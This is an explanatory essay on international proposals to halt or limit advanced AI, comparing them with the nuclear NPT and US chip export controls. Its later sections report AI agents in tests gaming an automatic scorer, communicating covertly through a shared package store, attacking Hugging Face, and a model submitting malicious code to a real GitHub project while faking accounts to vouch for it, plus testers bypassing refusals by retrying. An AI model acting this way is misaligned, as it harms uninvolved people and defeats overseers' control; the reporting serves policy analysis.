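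But algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, because researchers need it for their experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base their forecasts on the assumption that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If they are right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too. It would not stop that progress, since a laboratory could use the compute of one 10²⁴ FLOP run for a hundred experiments of 10²² FLOP, and the draft's training rules do not restrict experiments below that size.

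### The limits on research

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Article VIII covers research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for spreading a training run over many sites outside the monitored facilities. It also covers research on better AI chips and ways of making them, partly because more efficient chips reduce a data centre's electricity use and make it easier to hide.

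The Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under supervision, and "banned" research. States would have to prevent banned research at home and could not fund, host, publish or teach it. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

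The proposal treats sudden advances as a risk, as well as steady ones. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. The Technical Body could lower the thresholds in time to keep up with steady improvement, but it might get no warning of a breakthrough that size. Controlling data centres would also achieve little if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with few specialised chips.

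The draft's ban on research would be the hardest part for states to enforce. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and think that only a few hundred people are critical to building a frontier model. States could plausibly keep track of so few people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might work on an alternative approach unnoticed. The ban would therefore do more to slow progress at well-known laboratories than to prevent a discovery elsewhere.

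### States that stay out

Only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, under the same monitoring, and use existing AI models, though the coalition could withdraw access to both.

This pressure works because few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Taiwan's disputed status makes its membership awkward. One proposal is to copy its nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States although it is not a party to the NPT.

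If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions", which could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the state's actions. The proposal cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. It argues that states would act this way in any case, and that a clear rule would deter better and leave less room for abuse.

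The rule would also have serious weaknesses. Only members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits a strike before any attack. A small country would have to take the threat of a strike seriously, but the United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

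A state could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. This condition is a response to North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### The 2023 treaty and the bills of 2026

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulation of anything above 10²¹, before MIRI proposed its cap. Miotti's treaty was stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because states would have had to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. OpenAI would therefore have had to withdraw GPT-4.

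In other respects, the 2023 treaty required less of states. It did not ban research, and it left the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations. Miotti knew that better algorithms would weaken the cap, so he proposed that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, members would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year to keep it equally strict. After four years it would be below 10²¹, the treaty's own threshold for ordinary regulation. Diplomats would struggle to agree on cuts of that size every year, and each cut would affect more universities and small companies. MIRI's draft also allows the cap to fall, but its research ban is meant to make such steep cuts unnecessary.

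The campaigns and bills of 2026 were written for voters and national parliaments, and they cover what to ban in more detail than how to ban it. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and restrict AI. The bill also covers the precursors of superintelligence and envisages negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought it to Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to support it but was considering narrower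 measures on national security risks.

Sobel wrote that more than 125 parliamentarians had joined a coalition supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of the campaign, records two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

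U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements that prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

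The definition changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office at the time of the announcement, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release for the introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The earlier wording might have covered a product already on sale, OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president thought it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

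Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, which is similar to MIRI's definition. A definition based on capability is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to apply before a model exists. Scher and colleagues say they would also rather limit capability than FLOP, but chose FLOP because a regulator can calculate it in advance. The Sanders and Casar bill instead deals with this problem by pausing advanced development until regulators have written their rules.

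### Objections and the authors' replies

The paper acknowledges that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. It argues that most of the AI people use today would remain available and that specialised research in medicine and science could continue. It adds that regulators in other industries, such as nuclear power, already require strict precautions against risks much smaller than a 10% chance of extinction.

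The reply is persuasive to anyone who accepts a figure near 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower, or that alignment is easier than MIRI believes, would be giving up decades of better general-purpose models for little in return. The exemption for specialised systems also depends on regulators being able to distinguish a model for drug discovery from a general model that is good at chemistry, and developers would have an incentive to blur that distinction.

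The proposal calls banning research "normally a bad idea" but defends it as necessary, because capabilities come from compute and algorithms together and would keep rising if governments limited only one. It cites precedents, chiefly a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Another precedent, the American controls on cryptography, kept the technology from spreading freely only until 1996. The most encouraging example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists themselves agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. A ban on AI research would probably need the same support from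 AI researchers, many of whom now earn their living from the work it would stop.

Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence if its builders managed to align it. They suggest keeping the powers narrow and sharing them among several states. Dissidents in authoritarian member states would have good reason to doubt that these limits would hold.

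The cap is below the training compute of models already on the market in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is deliberately low, to leave a margin for algorithmic progress and because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. As a precedent for states accepting limits below what they already had, the proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. The comparison is only partly apt, because AI companies would keep their existing models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling systems that no newcomer could lawfully match, which would entrench their lead for as long as the halt lasted.

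The low cap would also come too late if the models in use were already dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. They judged that the models of August 2025 could not yet do this. Sanders and Casar said in a September 2026 press release that AI can now automate research to build smarter AI. If so, Scher and colleagues' draft needs inspectors who can tell what a model is working on, which they expect to be much harder than detecting a training run.

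Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy "right up until" they suddenly have it, and that a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change their minds. Since then, some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, but it has little chance in Congress. Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams thought he did not know the word's technical meaning, because he was proposing it as a new name for AI in general, but he also said plainly that he would not rein the technology in.

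The paper also describes a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together, and only later accept limits. Arms control has usually developed this way, but with AI, each year of preparation lowers the cap needed. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a cap that took effect after three years of such steps would have to start at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to be as strict as 10²⁴ is now. That is half the level at which monitoring would begin under the current draft.

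## How would a non-proliferation agreement for AI work?

Under a non-proliferation agreement, the states that already lead in AI would keep developing advanced systems, and other states would agree not to develop them in return for something they want. The model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. A halt, by contrast, would bind every state, including the United States and China.

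### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then. A country that built its first bomb later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

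In Article I the five promise never to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help another state to make them. MIRI's draft treaty for a halt borrows from this article but puts the duty on every member. In Article II all the other members promise not to make or accept nuclear weapons. Under Article III they let the IAEA inspect all the uranium and plutonium in their civilian programmes. Much of the inspectors' work is comparing what a country declares with what they measure, because missing material may mean that someone is building a bomb. No member may supply uranium or plutonium, or the equipment for producing them, to a country without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material.

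Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Japan, for example, runs nuclear power stations on these terms. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The treaty has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. So does North Korea, which joined and later announced its withdrawal. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and after more than half a century there are nine. The treaty helped hold the number down, but so did other things, such as American promises to defend allies.

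Inspection on this scale was new, and Finke attributes its acceptance to fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments would need to fear AI about as much before they signed a comparable agreement.

The nuclear powers have done worse on their side of the bargain. The nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed text. According to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), each deadlocked over a single regional dispute, most recently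 over Iran. The NPT is still in force because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### What the bargain would look like for AI

Negotiators would first have to decide what to restrict. The candidates are chips, model weights, algorithms and skills. Chips are the most similar to uranium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) observes that both are finite physical inputs needed to make the end product. Weights are the finished product, but they are a computer file small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Algorithms spread through papers and conversation, and skilled people change jobs and countries. Most proposals start with chips, which are the easiest of the four to count.

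Deciding which countries may hold the strongest AI would be harder than deciding which may hold nuclear weapons. AI capability rises gradually, with no dated event like a nuclear test to mark who qualifies, so any line is somewhat arbitrary. If only countries that had built a frontier model qualified, the United States might be the only one, and China, about seven months behind, would have no reason to sign. Canada and Britain might ask why they were excluded if negotiators set the line just low enough to admit China. Because companies build the models, each permitted state would also have to answer for what its companies did with them.

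| Part of the bargain | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted item | Nuclear weapons, and uranium or plutonium outside inspection | Large clusters of chips, and the weights of the strongest models |
| Permitted holders | Five states that tested a device before 1967 | Probably the United States and China, through their companies |
| What the others receive | Reactors, fuel and know-how, under inspection | Use of the models, or chips under inspection |
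| What the holders owe | Good-faith negotiations on disarmament | Undecided; perhaps limits on their own development |

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would offer imported chips as the reward, and Forethought's joint project would offer cheap use of its models. The chips would be harder to take back than the model access. A country that has imported a reactor still has it after a quarrel with the supplier, but a company can cut off online access to its model in minutes.

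### The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The fullest proposal for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. Their plan is narrower than the NPT. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They don't ask the great powers to give up their models, and expect them to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

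The proposal would treat the most advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and sealed cameras would monitor them between visits. If an owner declared chips broken or obsolete, inspectors would confirm that they had been scrapped rather than secretly sold.

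Changes to the chips' firmware, their built-in low-level software, could also help enforce the agreement. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, which is enough to tell which country it is in. It could shut down if it crossed a border without permission or if its licence ran out. Firmware could also limit which other chips it may connect to, making it harder for a smuggler to link a thousand chips into a training cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

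Information security would protect model weights and research ideas. The advice to companies ranges from restricting access to the weights to closing the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would help vet staff and share intelligence about hackers. The aim is to stop well-equipped terrorists and insiders who might leak a model out of conviction. The plan does not try to stop the best intelligence services, because that could take years and because removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, would send talent abroad.

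The plan therefore accepts that China may steal American models, but it treats publication as intolerable because that would put a model permanently within terrorists' reach. It proposes an international red line against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The remaining measures would apply to models that companies keep on their own servers. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and scan inputs and outputs. They would also check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Companies would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm. The plan uses liability rather than licensing because good practice changes faster than an agency could rewrite its rules.

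In theory, China has a reason to cooperate. The plan compares the situation to the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical stocks because neither country wanted them to reach third parties. It argues that if Washington guarded its chips for the same reason, Beijing might too. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese specialists from a dialogue that has met since 2019 also examine whether their governments could work together against misuse by non-state groups.

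But the plan has no counterpart to Article VI. Countries outside the leading group would get no promise that the leaders will slow down, and some of them would be the "pariah states" whose chips the others track. A government that doesn't fear AI terrorism would have little reason to join.

### American chip controls

The United States already restricts who may have advanced chips, but it does so alone and mainly targets China, where it bans sales of the most advanced ones. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was "very little clarity" about the goal of these controls. China gets nothing in return for them, and no international body checks compliance.

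Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), those that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers as a result. Black-market sales also continue. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that one of Nvidia's restricted chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

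On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting the rental of computing power from advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

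These controls resemble nuclear ones because they cover how the buyer uses the material after the sale. Their legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, a response at odds with the shared interest that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for.

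The same rule formally ended an attempt to control weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced that exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need a licence for any destination. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the regulation did not cover published weights and exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model. The drafters evidently saw no point in restricting what anyone could download. The department later said it wouldn't enforce the regulation.

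### The June 2026 order

For 18 days in June 2026 the US government tried restricting a model itself. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

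The order was prompted by a report that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the one case where Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, it says, every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, a Chinese model could give attackers any ability that the order kept from them.

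Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to its strongest models. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

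The order worked quickly as a non-proliferation measure. One letter ended worldwide access to a powerful model within hours, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a British hospital's security team.

Its legal basis was also uncertain. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Rasser blames the lack of a standard procedure for judging such claims, and wants Congress to create an agency with the power to judge them.

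The NPT's bargain included lasting access to civilian technology. If an AI treaty offered access to models, other governments would have to trust a supply that Washington had already cut off once without warning. Some would surely conclude that they needed their own model.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find no shortfall like the one left when a country diverts enriched uranium. Even though inspectors can look for missing uranium, nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It says the approach was "at least somewhat enforceable" because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

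AI has no sharp division between civil and military uses, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, this is where its similarity to nuclear technology ends. Article IV works because a country can have nuclear electricity without weapons-grade material, but in AI the civilian benefit and the dangerous ability often come from the same weights. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them can find the same flaws for a thief.

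Training runs are also "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs, according to Anthropic's view as quoted by Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to train one. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that strong models now run on local hardware, where no company can monitor them, and concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear inspections is no longer enough against AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction.

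AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that the nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That seems too sweeping. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of leading chips from a handful of suppliers, so chip controls can limit how many actors build the strongest current models. They are much less useful for keeping last year's best model from people who might misuse it.

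### Falling costs and Toner's objection

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner responds directly to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that AI may soon help people hack critical infrastructure or make pathogens, that some will try, that society isn't ready, and that one attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict non-proliferation can manage the danger.

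Toner argues that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly once someone has built it. Misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through engineering smallpox, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year whatever happens at the frontier. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

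The November chip rule shows how fast this could happen. Its limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful ones if the chips average 40% of their top speed. A company that rented just under the limit would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Biden administration wanted to control weights. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the company could match that model in about three and a half months if it started two years from now, and in under three weeks if it started three years from now.

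The estimate assumes that the renter knows the best current methods, which leading Chinese laboratories mostly do. An outsider would need longer, but could more easily wait for somebody to publish the weights. On UK AISI's estimate for hacking skills, that wait is a matter of months.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend chip controls by citing a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes a better model, but it doesn't show that a given ability will keep needing the same amount of compute, which is the point Toner disputes.

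Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies should use to prepare. When a frontier model is first shown to be capable of breaking into a power company's network, for example, everyone knows roughly what attackers will be able to do once cheaper models catch up. Governments and companies could help utilities overhaul their security and use the newest models to work on defensive software. They could also prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

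Anthropic has restricted access to its own models in line with this idea. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and Goldstein writes that the model could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks thought to be highly secure. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it gave the version with fewer safeguards only to selected defenders. Defenders who learn of a flaw before attackers do can fix it, but someone still has to install the fix at every hospital and water company that runs the software.

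Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, or the repairs too hard, to prevent a catastrophe, especially if several dangers arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse and says she is much less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

### What a temporary delay is worth

Supporters of non-proliferation can accept nearly everything Toner says about costs and still want the controls. Suppose that water companies need eighteen months to replace vulnerable software, and that a model able to exploit it will be free to download in six months. Attackers would then have a year to use the model against exposed systems. An agreement that delayed publication by six months would halve that period, even if the model was eventually released.

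Toner supports "limited, targeted" non-proliferation efforts and approves of the current lag before openly available models match closed ones. She finds that many advocates, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, although their public arguments imply permanent restrictions, which would require far more surveillance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the controls should last and how much intrusion they justify.

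The case for delay is stronger for biological weapons because defences take longer to build. A company can patch software in days, but a new vaccine takes months even in an emergency, and a better system for detecting outbreaks may take years.

A delay of more than a few months would need China's participation, since most leading developers there publish their weights. A narrow agreement not to publish models above a set level of skill in virology or hacking would require less from both governments than one that fully copied the NPT. Violations would also be fairly easy to detect, because the models would be public. Disputes would arise before release, over who tests a model and what level of skill is too high.

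## Would non-proliferation address the risks that safety work is about?

An agreement not to publish dangerous weights would be aimed at criminals and terrorists, but when Toner presses supporters of non-proliferation, she often finds that they are just as worried about AI taking over. She suspects that they talk about bioterrorists because a takeover sounds wacky to outsiders. Her own case against non-proliferation leaves takeover out, because people have long experience of new weapons falling into the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. An agreement that limits only who may build advanced AI could therefore work well against misuse and badly against takeover.

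### Misuse

Toner argues that misuse depends on a fixed level of AI ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. If so, limiting who may build AI reduces misuse only while few developers can reach that level.

For hacking, that period is short, and attackers face few obstacles once it ends. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the four-to-seven-month estimate, a full-length attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though that model didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

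The most advanced abilities may stay scarce for longer. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will match them.

Having fewer developers would help keep such abilities scarce. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. Like Toner, they want societies to prepare for the abilities that spread anyway. An agreement that limited the number of developers would give societies more time to prepare.

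Whether the permitted developers publish their weights matters more than how many developers are permitted. China would probably be one of the permitted states, and most of its leading companies publish their weights. The agreement would need a counterpart to the NPT's ban on transferring weapons, because publishing weights transfers them to everyone. Companies might ask to keep publishing models after removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this safeguard on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but further training may undo it.

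Even with a ban on publication, a criminal could get past the safeguards on a permitted company's model. A permitted government could also use its own models to attack others, as states already do with ordinary hacking tools.

### Loss of control

Non-proliferation would do least to prevent loss of control, because it would not restrict the developers most likely to build a system that people can't control. Two incidents in July 2026 involved such developers.

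In the first, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but one agent found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the AI testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They used it mostly to look for ways to trick the automatic scorer. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

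In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn something about the scorer, but he reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and the released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

In a UK AISI test later that month, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned Anthropic's hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

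Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst case. After the expected methods failed, the model mistook an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts, posing as real people, to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called it a "severe form of dishonesty", but said the model was trying to complete its assigned task and had no aims of its own.

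Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then investigated why the model had not stopped. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Telling the model that the target was a real person did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

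Anthropic's own replays were a little more encouraging. Infobae reports that the model started the attack in 83% of runs without an explicit warning beforehand and in 13% with one. Once the attack was under way, though, the model stopped it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted proof that real developers were involved.

Mythos 5 did worse than three other models, which started the same attack in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). But other companies' models have the problem too, and newer models are not reliably better. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Meta, Google and China's Moonshot have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according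 to The Indian Express.

An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would not have prevented either July incident. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be permitted developers, using chips they were entitled to own, and neither had published the weights. Neither incident was a full loss of control, since the agents were pursuing a test result and people could still end the runs. The worry is what similar behaviour would do in a stronger system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a swarm like OpenAI's could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast about a competitor's accident, although Amodei says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

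Non-proliferation would still reduce these risks somewhat. If OpenAI's unreleased model had been free to download, anyone with enough hardware could have launched a thousand unmonitored copies. Each additional developer also adds to the chance of an accident. If, for illustration, every developer with a sufficiently capable model had a 2% chance each year of losing control of it, the chance that at least one did so would be about 22% a year with twelve such developers and about 8% with four. But those four would be the first to reach the dangerous level, so if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the agreement would leave the earliest risk in place.

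### Racing, war and concentration of power

Keeping newcomers out would take some pressure off the leading companies. A company is less likely to skip a month of testing if no newcomer can overtake it in that time. But the agreement would permit OpenAI and its closest rivals, Anthropic and Google, so they would still face pressure from each other. Hendrycks and colleagues also did not design their non-proliferation measures to ease the race between the great powers.

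A badly drafted agreement could start a new race. Governments that saw a capability threshold coming would have a reason to cross it before the rule took effect. The NPT's drafters avoided this by choosing a cut-off date that had already passed. An AI treaty could do the same, for example by counting only models trained before negotiations began. That would probably limit the group allowed to have models above the threshold to two countries, and every other government would know this during the negotiations.

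The case that non-proliferation would reduce the risk of war rests mostly on the number of rivals. Two rivals with overwhelming AI systems form one pair that could misread each other in a crisis, while nine form 36 pairs. An agreement that kept the number at two would remove many possible conflicts, but not the one that people worry about most, between the United States and China.

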